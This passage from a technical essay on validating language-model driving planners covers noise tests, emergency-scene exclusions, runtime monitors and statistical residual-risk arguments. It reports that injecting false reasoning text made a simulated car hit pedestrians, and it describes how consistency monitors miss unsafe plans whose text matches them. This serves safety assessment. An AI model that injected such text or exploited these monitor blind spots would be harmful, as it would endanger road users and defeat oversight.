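| Passing | 177 | 70 (30–70) | 3.3% |
| Right turn | 40 | 70 (50–70) | 6.8% |
| Intersection | 344 | 70 (50–70) | 8.8% |
| Stop signal | 302 | 70 (50–70) | 11.8% |

The table shows why Priyadershi and Frtunikj want two numbers per scenario, a noise limit and the share of severe failures. Traffic lights and stop signs stand out even in a noisy image, so the model tolerates a lot of noise there, but when it fails, it may drive on where it should stop, which changes the whole path. In lane keeping, it fails at lower noise but usually drifts only a little. Passing and stop signals have the same noise limit, yet the share of severe failures is more than three times as large at stop signals. Priyadershi and Frtunikj propose that a scenario pass only if the noise is below its limit and the share of severe failures is below a ceiling, which they leave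 others to choose.

The severity figure does not include how often the explanation changes. Combining it with the paper's other counts gives severe failures of this kind in about 2.9% of all degraded runs at stop signals, 3.1% at intersections and 0.8% in lane keeping. Stop signals are then no longer the worst case, but their rate is still well above that of lane keeping.

The noise limits are also less certain than they look. At a noise level of 70, the average error over the classified clips was 2.214 metres, half a centimetre above the allowance of 2.209 metres, so the pooled limit was 50. When the researchers resampled the clips 10,000 times, stop signals reached a limit of 70 in only 56% of the draws. The 15% allowance is arbitrary, as the researchers acknowledge, and it permits more added error where the model is already less accurate, about 37 centimetres at stop signals and 20 centimetres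 in lane keeping.

Distance from the recorded path is a rough proxy for harm. A planner that stops for a hose scores badly if the recorded driver drove around it, while one that deviates only slightly can score well and still hit a cyclist. The study had no data on collisions or traffic violations, and it covered one model on one dataset.

The main limitation in the fire hose case is that noise tests only sensing. The van had a clear view, so its planner could tolerate any amount of noise and still drive over the hose. Setting separate limits for each scenario would even add a task that depends on judgement, because the car must identify the scenario before it can apply the right limit. In the study, labels supplied with the dataset identified the scenario.

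### Is excluding emergency scenes circular?

Driverless cars already get in the way of emergency crews. After a fatal gas explosion, a deputy constable had to drive an empty Waymo car out of the crews' way (DeLatte, *Waymo blocks Dallas road as first responders rush to explosion*, 2026). In July, NHTSA demanded that manufacturers solve what it called a pattern of driverless vehicles interfering with first responders (Moon, *NHTSA calls out autonomous cars for interfering with first responders*, 2026). Texas is introducing rules requiring emergency response plans from operators (EMS1, *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents*, 2026).

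A cautious developer might therefore add "no active emergency scenes" to the ODD. A critic could reply that this exclusion relies on the very ability it is meant to replace:

1. The developer excludes emergency scenes because nobody has shown that the planner judges them correctly.
2. The exclusion protects people only if the van recognises an emergency scene in time.
3. Recognising an emergency scene takes the same judgement as driving correctly in one.
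4. Therefore the exclusion works only if the van has the judgement that nobody has shown it to have.

Premise 1 describes normal practice. Under the York guidance, developers should consider further restrictions where they cannot demonstrate enough safety. Premise 2 is true unless somebody else keeps the van away from the scene.

Premise 3 is too strong. To drive correctly, the van must determine whether the hose is in use, whether ramps protect it and what the firefighter's gestures mean, but to leave its ODD it only has to detect that firefighters are at work. The argument therefore depends on how much easier that detection is, and on whether the scenes that mislead the planner also mislead the system meant to recognise them.

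*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) observes that engineers mostly turn to learned models because they cannot fully specify the domain. A developer who chose a language-model planner because nobody could list every scene it would face will therefore also struggle to list the scenes it should avoid.

Some conditions that depend on human purposes don't have this problem. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) argues that an ODD should cover what is legitimate as well as what is physically possible. Its example is a robot that could cross a crowded hospital corridor but isn't allowed to at certain hours. The robot can obey this rule with a clock and a map, without understanding why the hospital made it.

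### Proxies and maps

The simplest way to weaken premise 3 is to replace "emergency scene" with something easier to detect, such as flashing emergency lights, a fire engine or a person in firefighting gear. The van's perception software had already labelled the firefighter correctly, so a fixed rule to leave the ODD whenever a firefighter is in view, applied early enough, would have prevented the accident without a language model.

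Such proxies will miss some scenes, such as when the engine is parked around the corner or neighbours are fighting a fire before the crew arrives. They also cause false alarms, for example when an off-duty crew buys lunch. Ünal, Dierend and colleagues point out in *Operating Within the Operational Design Domain* (2026) that an unnecessary fallback in dense traffic is itself a hazard.

The developer should write the proxies into the ODD instead of the phrase "emergency scene". This would make the boundary objective, as ISO wants. Emergency scenes with none of the listed proxies would then fall inside the ODD, and the developer would have to test the van in them. If the ODD excludes only "emergency scenes", the developer can leave these cases out of the tests even though the van will still drive into them.

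Geographic limits can avoid the circle, because premise 2 no longer applies if somebody else identifies the scene. A fire service could send the address of each call-out to the van's operator, whose routing software would close the street to the fleet. Waymo took a similar approach with weather controls and map changes after its flood recall.

This works best for conditions that last for hours or days, such as a marathon or a burst water main. Fires and accidents are harder because a van may already be in the street when a fire is reported, and a crew may stop at an accident that nobody has reported. The operator would also need an arrangement with every fire service in its area and a reliable data link to each van.

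### Separate detectors

Developers can also give the van a separate component that detects when it is leaving its ODD. According to *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches*, some existing monitors check system-level conditions such as the vehicle's state or environment, while others define the domain by the ranges and distributions of the data. These boundaries do not always match. Both kinds of monitor could miss the hose, because it lies in a permitted street in good weather and changes only a small part of an ordinary-looking image. Priyadershi and Frtunikj also cite a 2022 method by Torfah and colleagues for learning a monitor that predicts ODD exits for a system whose inner workings are unknown.

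Vision-language models are attractive for this task because a developer can add a new condition by describing it in words. Ünal and colleagues tested four of them on 232 conditions, including road markings, weather and illegible signs. For each condition, people chose ten images that showed it clearly. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, identified the condition in 73% of the images, and GPT-4o in 72%.

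GPT-4o's rate varied widely with the wording of the prompt. It was 40% when the model received all 232 conditions in one list, and 73% when the researchers split the list among five "experts" and gave each one step-by-step instructions. Asking the model to name the type of street first cut the rate to 22%, because an early mistake carried over into the later answer.

Ünal and colleagues consider 73% too low for a detector that works alone on board, but useful for checking routes in advance. The models are old, and newer ones may well do better. However, the images were mostly daytime scenes, and the conditions, such as worn markings, were easier to define than an emergency.

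Research on misread scenes is closer to the van's problem. *Can VLMs Unlock Semantic Anomaly Detection?* (2025) concerns familiar objects in unusual arrangements and calls plain prompting unreliable. Its method has the model describe the street, infrastructure, movable objects and surroundings separately before judging the whole scene.

*Action-Conditioned VLM Monitoring for Autonomous Vehicle Semantic Anomalies* (Adejumo, Ankalkope and colleagues, 2026) includes a charged fire hose among its scenarios. In the paper's monitor, a vision-language model takes a video that stops before the outcome and predicts whether the scene requires the car to continue, slow, stop or wait. The monitor then compares this prediction with what the car did.

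On 235 computer-generated clips, the monitor caught 77% of the wrong actions and raised false alarms on 12% of the correct ones. A version that was given the best moment to make each prediction caught 65 of 70 cases in which the car reacted to something harmless, such as a stop sign on a billboard, but only 19 of 40 in which the car ignored a real hazard that looked unusual, which is the mistake the van made.

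These results give premise 3 some support. Once the monitor had an acceptable prediction of the required action, it made the comparison correctly in 180 of 181 cases. Almost all the difficulty was in working out what the scene required. But Adejumo and colleagues gave their model a harder task than recognising an emergency, so a detector that only has to find firefighters at work might do better.

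Speed is also an obstacle, because the monitor took a median of 47 seconds per clip on a data-centre GPU. *A Semantic Observer Layer for Autonomous Vehicles* (Runwal, Gajare and colleagues, 2026) describes a related system from the same research group that answers in about half a second. This system returns only "normal" or "anomaly" and hands control to a fail-safe system when it detects an anomaly with high confidence.

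To reach that speed, Runwal and colleagues compressed the model by storing its weights with fewer digits. With one compression format, the model detected only 10.6% of the anomalies in video, although it had performed competitively on still images. A developer therefore has to test the exact compressed version that will run in the van.

A detector adds little if it fails in the same scenes as the planner. Suppose the planner mishandles 1% of hose scenes and the detector misses 27% of those it should flag. If their errors are independent, both fail in about 0.27% of hose scenes. If the detector misses every scene that the planner mishandles, both fail in 1%. Such overlap is plausible because developers often start from the same few models. Runwal and colleagues' detector is derived from Qwen2.5-VL, and *Lost in Fog* describes Alpamayo R1 as using a vision encoder from the next generation,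 Qwen3-VL.

### Asking a person

A remote assistant has ordinary knowledge the planner may lack. SAE gives the example of a driverless vehicle that stops for an object that looks too large to drive over. An assistant looks through the vehicle's cameras, sees that the object is an empty bag and tells the vehicle to proceed.

The vehicle in this example stopped because it had identified a problem, whereas the van treated the hose as passable and so did not request confirmation. Remote confirmation therefore needs a trigger that does not depend on the planner recognizing a problem, such as the rule to stop for anything not known to be safe to cross. The workload could be manageable. If each of 1,000 vans sends five requests a day and each takes two minutes to answer, the operator needs about 167 hours of work a day, or 21 people on eight-hour shifts.

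People also make mistakes, as the remote assistant in Austin did when a Waymo car sent a query about the school bus. Kröger and Brettin, who studied how stranded automated cars get moving again, think remote operators are rather likely to make errors at first but may make fewer with experience. An operator may have to look after several vehicles at once with incomplete data, and act suddenly after hours of monotony. The hose would be a fairly easy case if the camera showed the crew, but an assistant who saw only a flat strip on the road might tell the van to proceed.

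### Instructions as an operating condition

Language-model planners can also take instructions, which the main ODD attributes in ISO 34503 do not cover. For example, a passenger might tell a robotaxi to pull up next to the fire engine. Two robotaxis on the same street in the same weather can behave differently because their passengers worded a request differently. An informative annex to the standard extends the ODD to conditions inside the vehicle, and a developer could add passengers' requests there.

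Researchers already vary wording as a test condition. In *Grounded Semantic Re-Binding for Robust Instruction Generalization in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a team trained a robot model without paraphrases and then tested it on paraphrased instructions. In one test, "pick up the larger red object" became "grasp the larger red object". Such tests check whether the model copes with rewording that should not affect what the robot does. A developer also has to test wording changes that should alter the robot's behavior, such as adding the word "not".

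The easiest restriction is a fixed menu of commands. If the menu has 20 commands, the developer can test each one in every type of scenario, which is impossible with free text. The ODD should also state who may give commands and which commands the van must refuse, since the robots in HazardArena often carried out dangerous ones.

A menu cannot limit what people outside the van say. American firefighters often call a hose a "line", so a firefighter might shout "Stay off the line!" at the van. A planner that takes "line" to mean the lane marking could avoid the marking and still drive over the hose.

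## The planner's written reasoning as safety evidence

A developer can trace a rule about fire hoses to the planner but no further, and some engineers hope the planner's written reasoning can fill this gap. If a VLA writes "Stop because a fire hose lies across the lane", an assessor could check that sentence against the rule, then check the trajectory against the sentence. *Drive the Thoughts* (Yu, Feng and Elbaum, 2026) calls such text a candidate specification for the accompanying trajectory.

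The planner's written reasoning can serve as safety evidence only if it meets two conditions. First, the text must cite things that are really in the scene and change when they change. Second, the action must follow from the text, so that a different decision in the text would have produced a different path. Agreement between the text and the path is not enough to meet the second condition, because the two can match even when the text has no effect on the path.

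### Does the text track the scene?

One way to test the first condition is to remove an object from the scene. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) did this in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*. They identified the object cited in each model's explanation as the reason for its manoeuvre, such as a stopped truck, then erased it from the camera frames, along with its shadow and reflections, and ran the model again. They prepared 157 such cases for Alpamayo 1.5, 164 for Alpamayo R1 and 104 for AutoVLA, a research model. The new explanations no longer described the missing object as present.

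That is encouraging, but the test could not reveal objects that a model should have mentioned and didn't, because the researchers took the objects from the models' own explanations. If the van's planner never mentioned the hose, nobody would choose it for removal.

Yu and colleagues directly checked 150 explanations from Alpamayo 1.5 against the scenes it was driving in, which were simulations reconstructed from real recordings. They counted an explanation as reliable if its facts were right, its manoeuvre was safe and its logic was coherent. Fifty failed, 43 of them because they relied on something absent from the scene or unsupported by the images. In one case the model wrote that it was keeping its distance from a vehicle ahead, but that vehicle was in the next lane.

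Reliability also varied with the manoeuvre, from 61 out of 75 for lane keeping to 16 out of 42 for lane changes and 3 out of 8 for yielding. Yu and colleagues chose the scenes for variety, so the one-in-three failure rate does not apply to ordinary driving. Still, the text was least reliable for decisions that need more interpretation, which are the ones an assessor would most want explained.

### Does the action follow from the text?

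Manalu and colleagues tested the second condition by editing the text and leaving the images alone. They used the three models above and ORION, another research model. In one edit, "Nudge left due to the stopped truck blocking the right side" became "Nudge right due to the stopped truck blocking the left side". Any new wording can shift a model's output slightly, so they also tried a paraphrase with the same meaning and subtracted its effect:

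effect of an edit = shift after the edit − shift after the paraphrase

The shift is the average distance between matching waypoints on the old and new paths. The researchers also blanked the cameras for comparison. The table, calculated from their results, gives the shift from each edit as a percentage of the shift from blanking the cameras.

| Model | Text deleted | Text replaced by filler | Decision rewritten | Decision negated | Decision from another scene |
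|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 0% | 3% | 19% | 18% | 14% |
| Alpamayo R1 | 7% | 1% | 15% | 3% | 2% |
| AutoVLA | 26% | 17% | 10% | 1% | 4% |
| ORION | 7% | 8% | −1% | 4% | 1% |

The first three rows come from 349 recorded driving events and the ORION row from 799 scenes in another dataset. AutoVLA and ORION responded mostly to whether they had any proper text and much less to its meaning. Only Alpamayo 1.5 responded clearly to all three changes of meaning, but the largest effect was 0.64 metres, compared with 3.28 metres when the camera images were blank.

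Blanking the cameras is a drastic comparison, and a nudge within a lane may need less than a metre of movement. Stopping changes a car's position far more: if a car travelling at 36 km/h brakes to a standstill at 3 metres per second squared, it is on average about 18 metres behind where it would have been at constant speed, measured over 6.4 seconds. An average effect of 0.64 metres therefore suggests that the model seldom carried out a new decision to stop or go.

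In *CausalDriveBench*, Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026) tried more extreme edits on a single scene, in which a car accelerates straight through a green light. They replaced the model's reasoning with five contradictory versions: a pedestrian is approaching, the light has turned red, accelerate, turn left, turn right. They tested the driving models Alpamayo 1.5 and OpenREAD and two general-purpose models. None of the four changed its path noticeably when it had camera images. OpenREAD began to follow the text once the researchers masked the images. Alpamayo 1.5 did not follow it even without images or information about the car's own motion.

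In contrast, *VLADriveBench* reports that changing the same Alpamayo model's written reasoning can change how it drives. On an empty simulated road, researchers at Uber repeatedly inserted text about a car ahead, and after 5.9 seconds Alpamayo 1.5 had travelled 20.1 metres less than with its own text. When they inserted text falsely stating that the road was clear, the simulated car hit a pedestrian near the kerb in all four runs and a pedestrian in the middle of the lane in three out of four. Without the false text, it had stopped every time. The false text had no effect when a stopped car blocked the lane.

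These findings conflict less than they seem to. In *VLADriveBench* the text shortened each plan by only about 0.4 metres over two seconds, and the large gap built up because the car replanned repeatedly with the same false text. The simulator's images also differed from the real ones Alpamayo was trained on, which probably made the model rely more on text. The Uber team therefore treats its figures as upper bounds. The CausalDriveBench test covers only one scene, and its result with every other input masked differs so much from those of the other two studies that the inserted text may not have reached the trajectory network properly.

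The text most plausibly has a modest influence on Alpamayo 1.5 that grows when the images give a weak signal. This matters for the van because a hose is a thin strip on the road, and in the images it is more like the pedestrian at the kerb than a stopped car. A false sentence about the hose could therefore do real damage.

### One cause, two effects

In editing experiments on Alpamayo R1, negating the decision in the written explanation had only 3% of the effect on the path that blanking the cameras had, and rewriting the explanation had 15%. In Priyadershi and Frtunikj's noise tests of the same model, the path departed about five times as far when the explanation changed as when it stayed the same, but this association does not show that the new explanation caused the larger departure.

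A common cause can explain both results, even if the trajectory network never reads the text. In a hypothetical set of 300 runs with noisy images, the noise hides something important, such as the edge of the lane, in 100 runs. Losing that information changes the model's explanation and also makes the path depart by five metres. In the other 200 runs, the noise hides nothing important, so the explanation stays the same and the path departs by one metre. Departures are then five times as large when the explanation changes, although the text has no influence on the path. Editing only the text leaves the images intact, so the path does not change.

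*VLADriveBench* found a similar pattern in ORION. ORION's text agreed with its actions more closely overall than either Alpamayo model's did, but the meaning of the text did not control the path. One text associated with braking shortened the planned path by 0.437 metres on average. The same words in random order shortened it by 0.429 metres, and the word "depicts" repeated many times shortened it by 0.846 metres.

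The common cause may not be the full explanation for Alpamayo R1, since rewriting the decision did have some effect. Researchers could separate the two influences by degrading the images while giving the model the explanation it wrote for the clean images. If the path still departed just as far, the images would be responsible.

A changed explanation can be a useful warning even if it has no effect itself. But the noise tests compared each degraded run with a clean run of the same clip, and a van on the road has no such clean run. Its developer would need a substitute, such as checking whether the explanation flips from one moment to the next.

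### Executing the stated decision

If a planner's written reasoning and its planned path disagree, either could be the better plan. *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (Wagner, Taş and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models for such disagreement using KITScenes LongTail, a collection of 1,000 unusual scenarios such as road closures, accidents and bad weather. In 50% to 97% of scenarios, depending on the model, the planned path omitted at least one steering or acceleration action stated in the reasoning.

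Wagner and colleagues then took the actions from the text and used a kinematic model, a simple set of equations of motion, to turn them into a path. They scored the result from 0 (crash) to 10 (comfortable and close to an expert's driving). Scores rose for eight of the ten models, including AutoVLA, which went from 3.13 to 3.90. For these eight, they conclude that the reasoning was adequate and the fault lay in generating the action.

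The two exceptions were Alpamayo 1.5 and Alpamayo 2, which already planned the best paths. Alpamayo 2's score fell from 5.06 to 4.69 when its path had to follow its written reasoning. Both Alpamayo models also did slightly better when the researchers hid the reasoning from the trajectory network. Six of the eight models that improved are general-purpose or robotics models, so the finding may apply more to models that are poor at drawing trajectories than to the ones a carmaker would choose.

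Wagner and colleagues argue that written reasoning is more trustworthy for audits than people assume, because it usually describes the better action. This is a reason for caution in safety assessment, because an assessor could approve a vehicle based on a sensible written plan when the vehicle actually does something else.

Executing the stated decision removes that danger and effectively turns a VLA into a chooser, so the assessor can trace the path back to a decision. But a short list of actions describes driving crudely. Even when Wagner and colleagues fed the expert driver's own actions through their kinematic model, the score was only 5.93. The method also doesn't explain why the model chose the decision, or make a bad decision safe: a van that executes "proceed slowly" still bursts the hose.

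### Training for consistency

Developers can also reward a model during training when its text and actions agree. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, built a critic, a second model that checks five links:

- from the scene to its description
- from the description to the justification
- from the justification to the stated manoeuvre
- from the stated manoeuvre to the path
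- from the justification directly to the path

They trained a driving planner with rewards for both an accurate path and the critic's approval. On about 20,000 German driving scenes, all five links held in 61.4% of its outputs, compared with 43.4% for a planner rewarded only for its path and 57.5% for one rewarded for reasoning like an expert's. Its average path error was slightly higher, at 4.32 metres compared with 4.17 for the planner trained on paths alone. However, Google's Gemini model both labelled the critic's training data and judged the final results, so the planner may partly have learned to produce outputs that Gemini rates highly.

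The benefit in dangerous scenes is much less certain. The researchers added hazards such as fires and falling cyclists to 66 images. The new planner responded correctly in both text and path in 7.6% of these images, compared with 4.6% for Alpamayo 1.5, a difference of about two scenes.

Foutter and colleagues accept that consistency is necessary for faithful reasoning but doesn't prove it, because a model can compute its action by another route and still write matching text. Rewarding agreement between the text and the action can therefore improve the text without giving it any influence over the path. *VLADriveBench* provides some evidence of influence. Inserted text affected Alpamayo 1.5, whose training rewarded agreement, three to five times as strongly as it affected Alpamayo R1. The newer model also had a stronger backbone and more training data, so the reward may not account for the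 whole difference. A planner that follows its text more closely will also follow text that is wrong.

Rewarding consistency might harm a model's understanding. CausalDriveBench includes 7,285 questions about what causes a car's behaviour, such as whether it would have driven on if the light had been red. Alpamayo 1.5 answered 36.9% correctly, less than the 45.8% expected from guessing. The general-purpose model that Chembu and colleagues treat as its parent scored 70.6%. They suspect that the consistency reward tied the model's reasoning to typical driving, based on a comparison of three driving models with different rewards, but nobody retrained a model to test this. Answers in an unreadable format also counted as wrong, which could account for part of the drop.

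### Checking consistency at run time

A monitor that compares text with path needs a definition of agreement, and the choice makes an enormous difference. Three studies of Alpamayo 1.5 produced these rates:

| Study | What counts as agreement | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Wagner and colleagues | Every stated steering and acceleration action appears in the path, in unusual scenarios | 16% |
| Manalu and colleagues | The path ends on the side stated in the text, left or right | 46% |
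| Yu and colleagues | A person judges that the path performs the stated manoeuvre, with unreliable texts excluded | 74% |

The middle figure probably understates agreement between the text and the path. Yu and colleagues show a path that ends 6.58 metres to the right, although the written plan is to nudge left. The lane bends right, and the car does move left within it to get around a rubbish bin.

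Their best monitor therefore gives another AI model the text, the planned waypoints and the path's position relative to the lane, taken from a detailed map. Among the 100 plans with reliable text, the monitor caught 21 of the 26 inconsistent ones and wrongly flagged 4 of the 74 consistent ones, using Claude Opus 5.5 as the judge.

Inconsistency is also a sign of danger, as human reviewers rated 27% of the inconsistent plans unsafe but only 3% of the consistent ones. The monitor flagged seven of the nine unsafe plans, along with 18 of the 91 safe ones. This is useful to a developer searching through logs, who could find most of the unsafe plans by reading 25 out of 100. But a van that stopped at every alarm would stop too often to be practical.

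Speed is another problem for an onboard monitor. Alpamayo produced ten plans a second in these tests, while a judge that reasons in text before answering took a median of 3.75 seconds per plan. A faster judge that outputs only probabilities took about a tenth of a second, but it wrongly flagged 22 of the 74 consistent plans. The developer could require two alarms in a row. With a small local judge, this raised the share of alarms that were correct from 58% to 88%, but reduced the share of inconsistent plans it caught from 88% to 60%.

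All these results also depend on people having first removed the plans with unreliable explanations, which nobody can do while a van is driving. Eight of the 50 plans they removed were unsafe.

A plan can also match the planner's written reasoning and still be unsafe. Two of the nine unsafe plans matched their text, as did five of the 15 in a separate set of hazardous scenes. This could easily happen with the fire hose. If the van's planner mistakes it for a cable cover, writes "Proceed slowly over the cable cover" and plans a path that does so, even a perfect consistency monitor would not flag the plan. Catching the error requires a check of the scene or of the path's physical safety that doesn't rely on the planner's text.

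### What an assessor can accept

The planner's written reasoning is useful for finding faults. If an explanation cites a vehicle that isn't there, or contradicts the path the planner produced with it, the developer knows which scene to investigate. The developer can then confirm the problem from the recording, so the explanation is useful even if it didn't cause the behaviour.

An assessor could also accept the text as a warning signal, subject to the same requirements as any other imperfect detector. The developer would have to measure how many unsafe plans it catches and how many false alarms it raises, using the deployed model version in the kinds of scene where the van will operate. The assessor should give little weight to the absence of a warning, since the text may accurately describe an incorrect interpretation of the scene.

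A planner's written reasoning cannot prove why the vehicle acted as it did. Suppose a van has an accident involving a hose, and investigators find "The way is clear" in its log. The planner may have misclassified the hose as harmless, or its trajectory network may have computed the path from the images without using the sentence. To distinguish these explanations, the investigators would have to rerun the recorded scene, once with the sentence changed and once with the hose erased from the images, and see which edit changes the planned path.

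## Test evidence and acceptable residual risk

Even after a developer has fixed every problem that hazard analysis and the planner's written reasoning reveal, the van will sometimes misjudge a scene. Residual risk is the risk that remains after all safety measures. Before the van may drive with nobody on board, someone has to decide how much residual risk is acceptable and how to show that the van stays within that limit.

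Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, trace how ISO 21448 deals with this:

1. The developer states an acceptance criterion, the limit below which the remaining risk counts as reasonable.
2. From the criterion the developer derives a validation target, a result that a particular test must reach, such as a number of hours without a dangerous error.
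3. Testers run the known hazardous scenarios on individual components and on the whole vehicle.
4. They estimate the risk from unknown scenarios.

Reviewers then recommend for or against release, and monitoring on the road later checks the estimate.

ISO 21448, the SOTIF standard, leaves any numerical limit on residual risk to the developer. *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (Putze, Westhofen et al., 2023) found that the relevant clauses do not require anyone to quantify risk, although ISO's own examples of criteria are quantitative. The literature review *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023) reports that the standard suggests 16 methods for evaluating residual risk but does not specify the number or probability of hazardous scenarios that may remain.

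### Choosing an acceptance criterion

Three kinds of criterion are common, and they treat the fire hose very differently.

| Criterion | What it demands | Effect on the fire hose case |
|---|---|---|
| Competent human driver | The van causes no more risk than a competent person would | Strict, because a competent driver hardly ever crosses a charged hose |
| Positive risk balance | The harm the van prevents outweighs the harm it adds | Lenient, because fewer ordinary crashes could offset some burst hoses |
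| Fixed rate | Harm stays below a stated number per hour or kilometre | Depends on the number and on which harm counts |

Developers can combine criteria for acceptable residual risk. Abbaspour and colleagues want a function to be no riskier than a competent human driver or the system it replaces, and its net benefit to outweigh any new risks.

A competent driver's crash rate is harder to measure than an average driver's because crash statistics include drunk, tired and distracted drivers. Waymo compares its cars' collision avoidance with a model of an unimpaired driver who is watching the hazard, but it cannot easily turn that model into a crash rate because nobody records how many miles such people drive.

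A fixed rate avoids the comparison, but someone must choose the rate. *When and How Severely*, for example, presents its ceiling on severe failures as an acceptance criterion under ISO 21448, but does not derive it from any level of risk society would accept.

ISO 21448 also requires, as Putze and colleagues quote it, that there be "no known scenario that could lead to an unreasonable risk for specific road users". Once the developer knows that the van crosses fire hoses, a low overall crash rate is therefore not enough to meet this condition.

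### How long a failure-free test must last

Suppose the van fails independently and at a constant average rate of λ failures per hour. The number of failures in T hours then follows a Poisson distribution, and the chance of seeing none is e^(−λT). The developer wants a test that a van worse than the target rate λ₀ would pass at most 5% of the time:

e^(−λ₀T) ≤ 0.05, so T ≥ −ln(0.05) / λ₀ ≈ 3.0 / λ₀

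An annex to ISO 21448 contains the same formula. The formula's "95% confidence" means that a van worse than the target would fail the test at least 95% of the time, not that a van that passes has a 95% chance of being safe.

| Target rate | Failure-free hours needed | Time for 1,000 vans working 3,000 hours a year each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 hours | About 30,000 | Less than 4 days |
| 1 in 1 million hours | About 3 million | 1 year |
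| 1 in 100 million hours | About 300 million | 100 years |

Vans that meet the target can also fail the test. A van with half the target rate has a 22% chance of passing, and one with a tenth of the target rate has a 74% chance. Betschinske and colleagues point out that testers may not simply extend the test after a failure, because repeated extensions would let more bad systems pass. Testers can allow for one failure in advance, but the test then takes about 4.7 / λ₀ hours.

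Developers can shorten the test by counting an event that precedes the harm and happens more often. ISO's example is an emergency brake that sometimes brakes needlessly. Suppose human drivers have one rear-end collision every 2 million kilometres, and the developer accepts the same rate for collisions that the brake causes. Testing that rate by counting collisions would take 6 million kilometres. If only one needless braking in 20 leads to a collision, the accepted rate allows one needless braking every 100,000 kilometres, which the developer can test in 300,000 kilometres.

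Putze and colleagues criticise two simplifications in this method. Several kinds of behaviour can cause the same harm, so the developer has to add up their contributions. The conversion factor can also depend on the system under test. For example, an automated car that prefers motorways will drive behind lorries more often, which changes how often a given mistake is dangerous.

For the fire hose, the developer could separately estimate how often the van meets a hose and how often it crosses one it meets. If the van meets a hose once every 10,000 hours and may cross one at most once every 100 million hours, it may cross at most one in every 10,000 hoses it meets. About 30,000 hose scenes without a crossing could then replace 300 million hours of driving, with some extra scenes to allow for uncertainty about how often hoses occur. Running that many scenes is feasible in simulation. But this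 method works only for triggering conditions the developer already knows about.

### Where the assumptions fail

The formula assumes a constant failure rate, independent failures, test driving that resembles later driving, observers who notice every failure, and software that does not change. A developer can meet the last assumption by freezing the software version. The other assumptions are doubtful for a planner whose errors cluster in unusual scenes.

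A thousand vans could complete 30,000 hours in four mild days in June. Under the formula, that would be enough for a target of one failure in 10,000 hours, even though the vans would have encountered no snow, no marathon and perhaps no large fire. More hours in the same conditions would not help, because the planner's failure rate varies with conditions.

Failures may also come in groups, which would make a failure-free test much weaker evidence than the formula implies. A large fire can put hoses across several streets, and vans running the same model may all make the same mistake. Suppose failures average one per 10,000 hours but come in groups of ten. Groups then occur once every 100,000 hours on average, and the chance of 30,000 hours without a failure rises from 5% to 74%.

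Observers may miss failures too. If a van rolls over a hose and the hose doesn't burst, the incident may go unreported. To find it, the developer would have to know that hoses matter and search the recordings for them.

### From the classic results to fleet data

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli argued that testing cannot establish the very low failure rates that life-critical software needs. Aircraft designers, for example, aim for fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. For that target, the formula gives a failure-free test of 3 billion hours, or about 340,000 years on one computer.

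Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). They showed that if an assessor starts with no useful knowledge of the failure rate, a system that has run for some time without failing has about an even chance of running that long again without failing. By the same calculation, after 30,000 hours without a failure, the van fleet has a 95% chance of completing about 1,600 more without one, which is less than two hours for each of 1,000 vans.

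In *Driving to Safety* (2016), a study for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated that a fleet of automated cars would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show that such cars cause fewer deaths per mile than American drivers. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

Waymo's driverless cars had covered about that distance, 271.3 million miles, by the end of June 2026. According to the company's data, they had about three crashes with a serious injury or death, while human drivers in the same areas would have had about 58. Injury crashes of all kinds were 82% less frequent. Waymo says its mileage is still too low to show a statistically significant effect on deaths alone.

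Independent research supports the general result. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), covered about 50 million miles driven by driverless Waymo cars from 2021 to 2024. Companies must report even tiny scrapes by automated cars, whereas human drivers often report nothing. The researchers therefore read each incident description and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. On that basis, Waymo's crash rate was 68% below that of human drivers. In Austin it was 3% higher, but Waymo had driven few miles there. In IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president called the cars safer "on a limited scale".

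The study recorded no fatal Waymo crashes, but this is weak evidence about Waymo's fatal-crash rate. Human drivers in the same areas were involved in a fatal crash about once every 45 million miles, so Waymo would have had only about one even at the human rate. A fleet with no fatal crashes needs about 136 million miles to show a rate below the human one, according to the failure-free formula. It needs about 286 million if it has two fatal crashes, regardless of who caused them.

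These figures cover one company's complete service, including its maps, sensors, operating limits and remote assistants. They combine many software versions, and the IIHS data end in 2024. Since Waymo describes its language model as an adviser, the record is at most evidence that a system with such an adviser can be safe. It provides no failure rate for a VLA that plans on its own. Crash data from supervised cars such as Li Auto's would not provide that rate either, because they measure the planner and the human driver together.

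### Coverage when scenes differ in meaning

Road testing is an inefficient way to find rare hazards such as fire hoses, so developers also build test scenarios deliberately. *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* concludes that ISO 21448 requires generated scenarios to represent the whole operational design domain and foreseeable misuse, and to help shrink the set of hazardous scenarios. Developers usually report coverage, the share of listed scenarios or conditions they have tested.

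Meaning can't be measured on a scale as rain and speed can, so the coverage figure depends on how finely the developer divides the categories. If the only category is "fire hose", one test gives 100% coverage. If the developer distinguishes charged from empty hoses, protected from unprotected ones, and scenes with and without a firefighter, there are eight combinations, and the same test of the same planner covers 12.5%.

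Estimates of how much remains unknown have the same weakness. The Good–Turing estimate, a standard statistical method, uses the number of event types seen only once to estimate the chance that the next event will be of a new type. If a fleet logs 10,000 unusual events and 50 of them are the only example of their type, that chance is about 50 in 10,000, or 0.5%. That would help with the unknown part of ISO's argument, but somebody still has to decide whether a hose between ramps is a new type, and the estimate doesn't measure how dangerous the new types will be.

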